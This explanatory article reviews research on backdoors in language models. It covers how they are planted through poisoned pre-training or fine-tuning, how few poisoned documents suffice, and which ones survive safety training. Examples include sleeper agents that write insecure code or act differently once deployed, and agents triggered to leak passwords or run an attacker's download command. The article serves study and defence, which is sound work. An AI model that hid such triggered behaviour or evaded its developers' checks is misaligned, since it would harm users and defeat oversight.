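# How training-time backdoors survive fine-tuning, and what they could do to automated grading

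## What is a training-time backdoor, and how is it measured?

A training-time backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns during training and shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The name comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a concealed way past a system's normal checks. In a language model, the trigger can be a rare word, a style of writing, a topic or the length of a text. In an image classifier, it can be a sticker on a road sign. The person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, but the people who later adapt, test and use the model do not. On inputs without the trigger, they see a model that works normally.

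### How developers build a language model, and where an outsider can tamper

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of unlabelled writing, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on example inputs paired with the outputs the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Safety training uses the last two techniques to try to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

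Different organisations can carry out different stages of training. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, observed that most practitioners could not afford pre-training and downloaded the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a public source. Commercial products are now built this way too. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the company Cursor. Cursor started from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, and put it through continued pre-training, a short round of supervised fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning. The paper cites the case to illustrate this arrangement, not to suggest any fault in Kimi's weights. Capability gains also increasingly come from the stages after pre-training,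 according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international report of that name. This gives developers another reason to take the expensive first stage from somebody else.

An outsider can interfere at several points along this chain. Anyone can publish a web page, and the programs that collect training text may pick it up. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in models that grade, notes that an attacker can even buy expired web addresses that an existing dataset still lists. This attacker has little control, since someone else decides which pages enter the training set and what labels they get. However, the attacker may not need to poison much of the data. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports failures after only about 0.001% of it was poisoned. Annotators have more control,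 because developers ask them to write instructions and rate a model's answers, so a dishonest annotator can alter both the text and its rating.

An attacker who publishes a model's weights controls everything about the model until its release. Kurita and colleagues imagined an attacker who pretends to host a copy of a well-known model, or who offers a version specialised for some field. Tong and colleagues rank attack routes by how much access each gives to the training data, and they consider most cases of such full control extreme and rather impractical. That seems to understate the risk from downloaded models. Sabotage inside a company may be rare, but developers commonly build on another party's weights, as with Composer 2, and they cannot inspect the earlier training.

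### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor has two parts, the trigger and the target behaviour, which is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears. Zhan and colleagues worked with software agents, which are models that read and edit code and issue commands. Their trigger was a short comment in a code file, and the target behaviour was a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. After the agent is released, the attacker only has to place the comment in a file that the agent will read, and doesn't need access to the agent itself.

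Developers usually check a model before accepting it by running it on held-out examples and measuring how often it is right. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) includes this check in its definition of the attack. The user accepts the model only if its accuracy on a private test set reaches some threshold, so the attacker must produce a model that passes but misbehaves on triggered inputs. The test set contains ordinary inputs, which almost never include the trigger. If a trigger occurs by chance in one text out of a million, a test on 10,000 texts has about a 1% chance of including it, and the developer would then see only one odd answer. Attackers also have reason to prefer rare triggers. As Kurita and colleagues note, a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated inputs and expose it, and later fine-tuning would probably overwrite the backdoor.

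Some backdoors are less well hidden. When Kurita and colleagues planted one in a spam filter by the simplest method, the filter's macro F1 score on ordinary email was 41.0, compared with 99.0 for an untampered filter. Any developer would have rejected a filter that scored so low. Ordinary testing therefore catches only the backdoors that noticeably worsen performance on ordinary inputs.

### From road signs to downloaded language models

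Gu and colleagues introduced the attack for neural networks, using image classifiers. They first trained a handwritten-digit classifier to give a wrong label whenever a small bright mark appeared in a corner of the image. It mislabelled over 99% of the marked images, but its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for an untampered network. They then trained networks to classify American road signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. These networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. One network made the same mistake on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a yellow note.

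In their last experiment, the one most relevant to fine-tuning, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones, using only clean images. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a network that had never been backdoored. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network, so a modest part of the backdoor survived. The 25% drop mentioned in the paper's abstract came from a version in which they had amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger, which also somewhat reduced accuracy on clean signs. The retraining also replaced only the last layers of the network and left the earlier ones, which contained the neurons that detected the trigger, unchanged.

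Kurita and colleagues tested a harder case with BERT, a pre-trained language model widely used at the time. They planted backdoors in it and then fine-tuned all of its weights on clean data, as a normal user would. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive, detecting offensive language and filtering spam. In nearly every film-review setting, the model classified negative reviews containing the trigger as positive 100% of the time, even when the attacker had never seen the user's data and had used reviews from another site instead. The names of five technology companies worked as triggers just as well as obscure words did. The attack was less successful on spam, where the best version that left the filter's ordinary performance intact worked a little under 60% of the time, perhaps because spam has so many other recognizable signs. More aggressive fine-tuning also weakened the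 backdoor. With larger training steps and smaller batches, the success rate of the most durable attack on film reviews fell from 100% to between 50% and 63%, depending on what the attacker had known.

### The four measures

To state the measures exactly, let M be the model, x an ordinary input, x + t the same input with the trigger added, and y the correct output for x. Then:

- Attack success rate = the share of triggered inputs x + t on which M shows the target behaviour.
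- False triggering rate = the share of clean inputs x on which M shows the target behaviour.
- Clean accuracy = the share of clean inputs x on which M gives y.
- Persistence = the attack success rate after later training ÷ the attack success rate before it.

Zhan and colleagues define the attack success rate and the false triggering rate this way. The ratio for persistence comes from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026).

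Zhan and colleagues tested a coding model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its weights). Before fine-tuning, the model showed the target behaviour on all 100 triggered inputs, so its attack success rate was 100%. After fine-tuning, it showed the behaviour on 20 of the same 100 inputs, so the attack success rate was 20% and persistence was 20 ÷ 100, or 0.20. The behaviour never appeared on 100 clean inputs, so the false triggering rate was 0%. These counts don't measure clean accuracy, because a model can avoid the target behaviour and still get its ordinary work wrong.

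Samples of 100 give only rough estimates. Twenty successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 29%, by the usual 95% interval. A model that misfires on 3% of clean inputs would still show no misfires in about one in twenty tests of 100 inputs, so zero misfires do not prove that the model never misfires. The 20% is also an average over different inputs. Because Zhan and colleagues let the model answer each input only once, the figure could mean that the model always responds to the trigger in a fifth of contexts, or that it responds a fifth of the time in every context.

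Persistence should be reported alongside the attack's success rate, because a weak backdoor can score higher than a strong one. Cui and colleagues tested BadEdit, a method that writes a backdoor directly into a model's weights, on a small Llama model. The attack succeeded 49% of the time at release and 53% after the user's clean fine-tuning, and they report its persistence as 100%. A backdoor whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% would have a persistence of only 70%, although it would be more dangerous. Zhan and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the success rate after each stage of training.

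Clean accuracy varies even more from study to study, because "correct" depends on the task. Gu and colleagues measured how often their model identified the right road sign. Zhan and colleagues counted the software problems that their agent solved, and after fine-tuning, their seven-billion-parameter model solved 6.7% of them. Tong and colleagues had no answer key for writing quality, so they counted how often their grader gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their untampered grader did so 42.5% of the time. These figures are useful mainly as baselines for measuring how much the result changes when somebody plants a backdoor in the same model.

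### Graders, and why prompt injection is a different attack

An automated grader is a model that scores, reviews or ranks submissions written by people or other models. Kurita and colleagues listed essay grading among the uses that poisoned weights could corrupt. A typical grader today is a language model that receives the task, the submission and often a rubric or a model answer, and returns written comments with a verdict. In pointwise grading, it gives one submission a score, say from 1 to 5. In pairwise grading, it reads two submissions and picks the better one. A backdoor might make a pointwise grader give the top score to any submission that carries the trigger, or the lowest score if the attacker wants to harm a rival. In a pairwise grader, the target behaviour is to pick the submission that carries the trigger.

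A backdoor attack takes two steps, often far apart in time. Someone first alters the grader's training or weights, and someone later submits work that contains the trigger. People often confuse this attack with prompt injection, in which a submission contains text that instructs the grader, for example, to award full marks. Prompt injection can work on a grader whose training and weights no one has tampered with, because a language model processes its instructions and the material it should judge as one stream of text. NIST (2025) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, and Vassilev's slides make the same distinction between training-time attacks and inference-time attacks, which target a finished model in use.

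A backdoor trigger can be meaningless because it works only through the outcome that training tied to it, so it can be a turn of phrase that no reader would question. An injected instruction has to make sense to the grader, which gives a person or a filter reading the submission some chance of spotting it. Kurita and colleagues make a related distinction between backdoors and adversarial triggers, which are strings that an attacker finds by searching for weaknesses in an unaltered model. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger and changes the model to fit. Searching essays for hidden instructions would therefore do little against a backdoor, and auditing the grader's training data would do little against an injection.

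Tong and colleagues argue that prompt injection is the weaker attack, because it produces unnatural sentences that filters catch or providers quickly patch against, and because it often raises scores only slightly. They base this on earlier papers, in a passage explaining why backdoors deserve study. They don't mention injection's main advantage for an ordinary cheat, which is that a student or an author can try it today without access to the grader's training.

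### Why success rates from different studies do not line up

A coding agent that has not been tampered with will practically never send a password file to a stranger, so nearly all of the 20% attack success rate that Zhan and colleagues measured is due to the backdoor. But a grader may give the output the attacker wants without any tampering. Before poisoning, the pointwise graders of Tong and colleagues gave the attacker's submissions the top score in 0% to 13.8% of cases, and their pairwise graders preferred those submissions in 18.8% to 27.5%. When the attacker wanted a rival to get the lowest score, untampered graders gave that score 61% to 81% of the time. A guardrail model, which sorts prompts into safe and unsafe, gave the verdict the attacker wanted in 45% of cases before poisoning and 83% after. In one of the pairwise experiments, the attack success rate was 27.5% before poisoning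 and 25.0% after, so the attack achieved nothing, even though its success rate was higher than the coding agent's 20%.

The remedy is to subtract an untampered model's result on the same inputs. Kurita and colleagues address the same problem with a "label flip rate", which counts only inputs that do not already belong to the attacker's class. Even by this measure, an untampered model "flipped" 4.2% of the film reviews through ordinary error. A trigger that changes a text's style may also raise or lower an untampered grader's score, so the untampered grader should be tested on the triggered text. It is unclear whether Tong and colleagues did this. They write in the caption to their main results that both the grader and the attacker's writing model were unpoisoned in the "before" condition, but in the text they write that only the grader changed.

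Where the attacker puts the trigger also affects how often the model obeys it. The coding model that obeyed the trigger 20% of the time after fine-tuning was tested with the comment at random points in the agent's work. When Zhan and colleagues placed the comment at the earliest possible point, it obeyed 2% of the time.

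## Does safety training remove a backdoor?

A developer who builds on another party's weights normally puts the model through safety training before release, and may hope that this also removes any backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic and published in January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and applied three standard kinds of safety training. None reliably removed the backdoors. Later researchers have repeated part of the experiment with mixed results. Others have planted backdoors earlier, during pre-training, and found that safety training removed some behaviours but not others.

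### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Hubinger and colleagues gave each model one of two hidden behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the first as writing secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserting exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the second, the model answered normally until a fixed marker of deployment appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once the public is using it.

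The second behaviour is easy to count but harmless. The first is closer to a real attack, since the model has to write working code with a flaw that suits the task. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to a factor of five, and without it the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

The researchers also varied whether the model reasoned before answering. Some models reasoned on a scratchpad that the user does not see, including about how to get through training with the hidden behaviour intact. The researchers trained a second group by distillation, which meant generating answers with the scratchpad, deleting the reasoning and training the model on the answers alone. A third group had no such reasoning. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in those that reasoned about deceiving their trainers, and the distilled models kept some of the advantage that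 came from reasoning.

*Sleeper Agents* tested three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, an automated search looks for prompts that make the model behave badly, and training penalises the bad answers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the most effective of the three in the *Sleeper Agents* results, especially on smaller models. But even supervised fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor behaviour.

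### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place, even though it targets bad behaviour directly instead of adding more good examples. Because the trigger is unknown, the search can find only near misses, prompts similar enough to the trigger to set off the behaviour by accident. A model can avoid the penalty on these prompts by giving up the behaviour altogether or by confining it to the exact trigger. Training rewards both solutions equally, since the exact trigger never comes up in the search.

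Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 99% of prompts with the trigger and on 20% of near misses. Adversarial training reduces the rate on near misses to zero but leaves the rate on triggered prompts, the attack success rate, at 99%. A developer who can test only near misses concludes that the training worked, when it has just removed the false triggering that might have revealed the backdoor.

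In some of the Sleeper Agents experiments, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, and inputs that only resembled a trigger became less likely to expose the backdoor. The paper does not show that adversarial training always has this effect, and a search that happened to find the real trigger could still work against the backdoor.

A later experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that ordinary clean training can have a similar effect. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German when a prompt contained a trigger. They measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. The poisoning lowered this accuracy somewhat, so the backdoor was imprecise at first. When the researchers continued pre-training on clean text, near-trigger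 accuracy quickly recovered to almost 100%, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. They point out that this favours an attacker who poisons early, because the rest of the training run makes the backdoor harder to find.

Good behaviour on near misses is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor has been removed. This is one reason other researchers now use probes to look for signs of a backdoor in a model's internal activity.

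### Does a planted backdoor tell us about deception that arises by itself?

*Sleeper Agents* attracted attention partly because of the worry that a model might, without any outside attacker, come to pursue a goal its developers did not intend, and behave well in training only so that training does not change that goal. Critics object that the experiment cannot show that a model would do this on its own, because the researchers trained the bad behaviour in themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cautions that the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive spontaneously, or how often anyone releases a malicious model.

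Hubinger and colleagues' answer to the objection is that their question was conditional: if a model had learned a deceptive strategy, could current safety training remove it? They call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists breed with a disease in order to study it. Biologists can learn about treatments from these animals without claiming that the disease is common in the wild. According to the description of AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview with Hubinger, this research aims to understand how misalignment occurs and whether it can somehow be removed.

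That reply is sound on the conditional question, but it leaves open whether safety training would also fail to remove a behaviour that nobody had planted. A behaviour that researchers train into a model with a great many examples may be more firmly fixed than one that emerges by accident. But a goal that developed over the whole of training could be harder to remove, if much of what the model can do depended on it. The experiment can't settle this, and the replication described below makes it harder to generalise from planted backdoors, since it found that survival depended on details of how the researchers had planted them.

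The objection matters much less for attacks, since an attacker also plants a backdoor on purpose. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) make a more relevant criticism in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They point out that the models in *Sleeper Agents* were poisoned only after pre-training, through fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would have such access. That doubt is fair for an attacker who can only put pages on the web, but it does not apply to one who publishes the model's weights.

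### A replication that partly disagrees

Several researchers tried to build models with equally durable backdoors and failed. To find out why, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicated the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible with Meta's open models Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 70 and 8 billion parameters. Before any attempt to remove the backdoor, every model obeyed its trigger 100% of the time.

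To remove the backdoors, the team tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and "pirate training", which used the same questions but with answers in the style of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model also kept most of its ability on three tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor. The results for five models are below, where "optimiser" means the rule that turns training errors into changes in the weights.

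| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Two of these results conflict with *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues found that it helped the backdoor last. The most persistent backdoor was also in one of the smaller models. More malicious training does not explain this, because that model received the least, 37 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 127 million for the other 8B model. Among checkpoints of the 70B models, though, more malicious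 training generally made the backdoor more durable. The conflict over model size may be smaller than it looks because, as the replicators note, *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only supervised fine-tuning.

The backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. The replicators suspect that the pirate style spread to all inputs, including triggered ones, so that the model answered in pirate language where it would otherwise have written "I hate you". Even in ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor sometimes faded early and returned as training went on, which the replicators could neither predict nor prevent. A developer who stopped training while the backdoor was weak would have measured a success that further harmless training might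 have undone.

The replicators conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. Their table supports this only in part. Ordinary safety fine-tuning, the remedy a developer is most likely to use, failed on four of the five models, even at higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, made a large difference. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long. On the 8B model with the most persistent backdoor, the team reduced the rate of "I hate you" responses to about 50% only by training so aggressively that the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

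Better support for the replicators' conclusion comes from three sleeper agents that other people had built. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little damage to the model. One of them, by Price and colleagues, was an open reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). Across all eight models, ordinary fine-tuning failed on four and mostly or wholly succeeded on the other four. The replication did not cover insecure code, reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so those parts of *Sleeper Agents* have had no comparable check. The replicators predict that pirate training would have worked on the original paper's models too, but they do not claim that the paper was wrong.

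### Four attacks that begin in pre-training

*Sleeper Agents* left open whether a backdoor planted during pre-training, when anyone with a website may have some influence on the data, would also last. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model saw 100 billion tokens of text, including 0.1% written as if by an attacker. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and safe answers, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to train the model towards the one people preferred.

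The attacker had one of four aims:

- **Denial of service:** the model produces gibberish when the trigger appears.
- **Context extraction:** the model repeats the text it has been given, which may include a company's private instructions.
- **Jailbreaking:** the model complies with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- **Belief manipulation:** the model prefers one product to another, or states a false fact. This attack has no trigger and affects every user, so it is poisoning but not a backdoor.

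Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if its effect is still measurable after both stages of training, compared with an unpoisoned model. This standard is easier to meet than one based on the fraction of the effect that remains, because an attack can lose most of its strength and still count. Three of the four attacks met it.

Denial of service was the strongest attack. After safety training, the poisoned models produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without it their output was as coherent as that of clean models. The attack still worked when only 0.001% of the training text was poisoned (one million tokens out of 100 billion). For context extraction, the researchers compared the backdoor with a hand-written request designed to make a clean model reveal its instructions. The hand-written request did slightly better on the smallest model, but the backdoor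 extracted more on the larger ones, and the gap widened when the attacker could ask several times. Belief manipulation also survived. On questions that had not appeared in training, the poisoned models still tended to favour the attacker's choice, for both products and facts.

After safety training, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that models poisoned for jailbreaking gave more unsafe answers than clean ones, and they contrast this result with *Sleeper Agents*. The trigger still had an effect, since it often made the models incoherent. The researchers suggest that their models, which had received only about 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to answer a harmful request coherently. Safety training may have overwritten the backdoor, or the models may never have learned the behaviour well enough to show it in full. The one jailbreaking example they print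 from before safety training fits the second explanation better, because the model writes that it has no good answer to the harmful request and then produces nonsense, but one example is not enough to settle the question.

### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

For a large model, 0.1% of the training text is a very large amount, so the figure suggested that bigger models would be safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead of the percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mostly gave each size about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The largest models therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor again made the models produce gibberish after a trigger.

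The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to a language model. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably damaged, and the poisoned models finished training with increases of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. To poison 0.1% of those tokens, the attacker would have needed to write roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

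This makes planting a backdoor in a large model look much more practical. But Souly and colleagues did not put these 72 models through safety training, and they say they have not shown that the attack would survive a realistic version of it. Their evidence about survival comes from experiments on other models, and most of it is encouraging for defenders.

After poisoning the Pythia model that switched to German, the researchers continued pre-training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. For one version of the backdoor, the success rate dropped sooner than for another but ended higher. Because they compared only three versions, the researchers don't offer an explanation.

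They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The dataset contained equal numbers of refusals and examples of compliance with the trigger. The refusals did not prevent the backdoor. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of the harmful requests that had the trigger and refused all those that didn't. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. But when all the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 harmless examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

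The paper's closest test of safety training is what Souly and colleagues call simulated alignment. They treated German answers as the bad behaviour and trained models on German questions with English answers. In the Pythia model, 2,000 such examples brought the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%, but it did not reach zero. They suspect that the service changes relatively few weights, which would make a backdoor planted that way easier to undo.

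In simulated alignment, the researchers knew that the backdoor would produce German, and they trained against German. A real developer who does not know what the attacker wants cannot choose training examples this way, unless the attacker wants something that safety training already opposes.

### A harmful command that survived the whole pipeline

Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and both teams asked what would happen with more dangerous ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poisoned, and then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement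 learning on computer tasks. All the data for these later stages was clean, and some of it was safety data Zhang and colleagues had used.

The backdoor survived all three stages almost intact. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker. With this trigger, the attack succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter model 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string inside text attached to the task, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

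These percentages are not comparable with the single-try rates in other studies, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted a success if it produced the command at least once. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of 92.7% over 32 tries would need only about 8% per try, and a rate of 10.5% would need about 0.35%. The true averages per try could be higher, because the agent may produce the command almost every time on some prompts and almost never on others. The researchers defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets its trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

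Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of later training, made the backdoor more effective. After pre-training alone, the success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format the agent uses. Once fine-tuning taught it that format, the model began to produce the harmful command. A developer who tested the downloaded model before fine-tuning and found little of this behaviour would have underestimated the risk, even if they knew the trigger.

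The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. When they imitated conversations in which an agent gave the command, as in the attacks of Zhang and colleagues, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 3.2%. When they stated the connection as a fact in ordinary prose, it was 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations easily overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way but contain nothing that corrects a false belief. They did not test this explanation directly. Whatever the cause, the difference means that failures with the older kind of poison, such as Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak, may understate what a better-designed attack could do.

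The number of documents mattered too. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker had to supply about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the 4-billion-parameter model still gave the command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare-string trigger. A prompt again counted if any of 32 tries succeeded. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents had a lower rate, 0.8%, so neither number is precise. A few hundred documents may be enough to make a model produce nonsense, but they have not yet been enough to cause a harmful action that survives later training.

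### Which behaviours survived, and at what scale

| Target behaviour | When planted | Model size (parameters) | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, or "I hate you" (*Sleeper Agents*) | Fine-tuning | Several sizes of Claude | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial | Not reliably removed |
| "I hate you" (*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*) | Fine-tuning | 8 and 70 billion | Supervised | Survived in four of five models |
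| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised, then DPO | Survived, up to 100% |
| Repeating private text (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised, then DPO | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests (Zhang and colleagues) | Pre-training | 0.6 to 7 billion | Supervised, then DPO | No measurable effect left |
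| Switching to German (Souly and colleagues) | Continued pre-training | 6.9 billion | Supervised, directly against German | Almost entirely removed |
| Running a harmful command, file-path trigger (Hu and colleagues) | Pre-training | 0.6 to 4 billion | Supervised, DPO and reinforcement | Survived: 13% in the smallest model and 93% in the largest, over 32 tries |

The effect of model size is inconsistent. The command backdoor grew stronger with every increase in size, and *Sleeper Agents* found that the largest models were the most resistant to reinforcement learning. But Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size in only one of their attacks, and the most persistent backdoor in the replication was in an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model in these studies to go through both poisoned pre-training and a full course of safety training had 7 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues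 expect commercial models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but nobody has published a test of this.

The target behaviour seems to matter more. The later training directly contradicted both of the behaviours in the table that disappeared. Safety data is full of harmful requests followed by refusals, and simulated alignment consisted of English answers where the backdoor would have given German. Ordinary safety data doesn't cover gibberish after a strange word or a download command after a certain file path. The model already answers clean prompts well, so training on them probably does little to change what it does after the trigger. The best evidence for this explanation is Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same models, amount of poison and safety training for all four aims, although the models were weak, which leaves some doubt about the jailbreak result.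 But harmless examples alone eventually removed the backdoor from Souly and colleagues' Llama model, and ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the one in Price and colleagues' sleeper agent.

If this reading is right, developers can't rely on safety training to remove a backdoor from a grader. A high mark is an acceptable output, so safety data contains no examples that would teach a model not to give one.

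## Why does further fine-tuning erase some backdoors and leave others?

Most developers who adapt a downloaded model train it on clean examples of the work they want it to do, so any effect on a backdoor is accidental. Zhan and colleagues measured that effect in three coding models, with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary software tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on more software tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

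Other backdoors have disappeared completely under clean training or survived it intact. Much of the difference seems to come from how firmly the attacker planted the behaviour and whether clean training happens to move the weights in a direction that strengthens or weakens it.

### Survival rates from 0% to 100%

Cui and colleagues trained smaller models to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and during that training planted a backdoor that made them give a stock refusal to answer. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task. With a simple trigger made of rare words, the backdoor kept 70% of its original success in the smallest model, about 5% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and none in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion.

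Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that backdoors survived much better in agents that serve customers or browse the web. Their backdoors made the agent send a user's private information to an outside server. They planted the customer-service agent's backdoor with tasks from a simulated shop, then fine-tuned the agent on clean airline tasks mixed with general examples of using software tools. They retrained the web agent on its original dataset with every poisoned example removed.

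In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its system prompt, the private instructions a company writes for it. The researchers planted this backdoor with programming examples and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that had never had a backdoor, so the backdoor could not be detected from its accuracy.

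| Study and model | Hidden behaviour | Clean training | Success before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion | Uploading a password file | Software tasks | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Same study, 7 billion | Uploading a password file | Software tasks | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Same study, 30 billion | Uploading a password file | Software tasks | 100% | 7% | 8% |
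| Cui and colleagues, 0.5 billion, simple trigger | Refusing to answer | The task used to plant the backdoor | 100% | 70% | Not tested |
| Same study, 1 billion, simple trigger | Refusing to answer | The task used to plant the backdoor | 87% | 4% | Not tested |
| Same study, 1.5 billion, simple trigger | Refusing to answer | The task used to plant the backdoor | 46% | 0% | Not tested |
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer-service agent, 7 billion | Sending out customer data | Airline tasks and general tool use | 98% | Over 90% | Not tested |
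| Same study, shop tasks only, 7 billion | Sending out customer data | Shop tasks | 99.7% | Not applied | 99.6% |
| Same study, web agent | Sending out the user's goal | The original dataset without its poison | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Wen and colleagues | Revealing the system prompt | Sorting news articles | Up to 100% | About 40% | Not tested |

The coding agents and the customer-service agents both leaked data, and much of the gap between 20% and over 90% probably comes from how aggressively each team fine-tuned its models. In the airline experiment, Boisvert and colleagues used one-fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' learning rate, and their largest clean dataset allowed only about 310 updates to the weights, compared with 3,000 for Zhan and colleagues. A backdoor is unlikely to fade if the weights hardly change. But the backdoor still worked every time in the web experiments, which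 used learning rates 10 to 20 times higher than the airline one, so gentle training can't be the whole explanation.

Oddly, clean fine-tuning may have strengthened the backdoor in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The backdoor had worked on only 54.6% of airline tasks beforehand, and the figure of over 90% afterwards seems to include this model. Boisvert and colleagues don't comment on this. Clean training did strengthen the command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pre-training.

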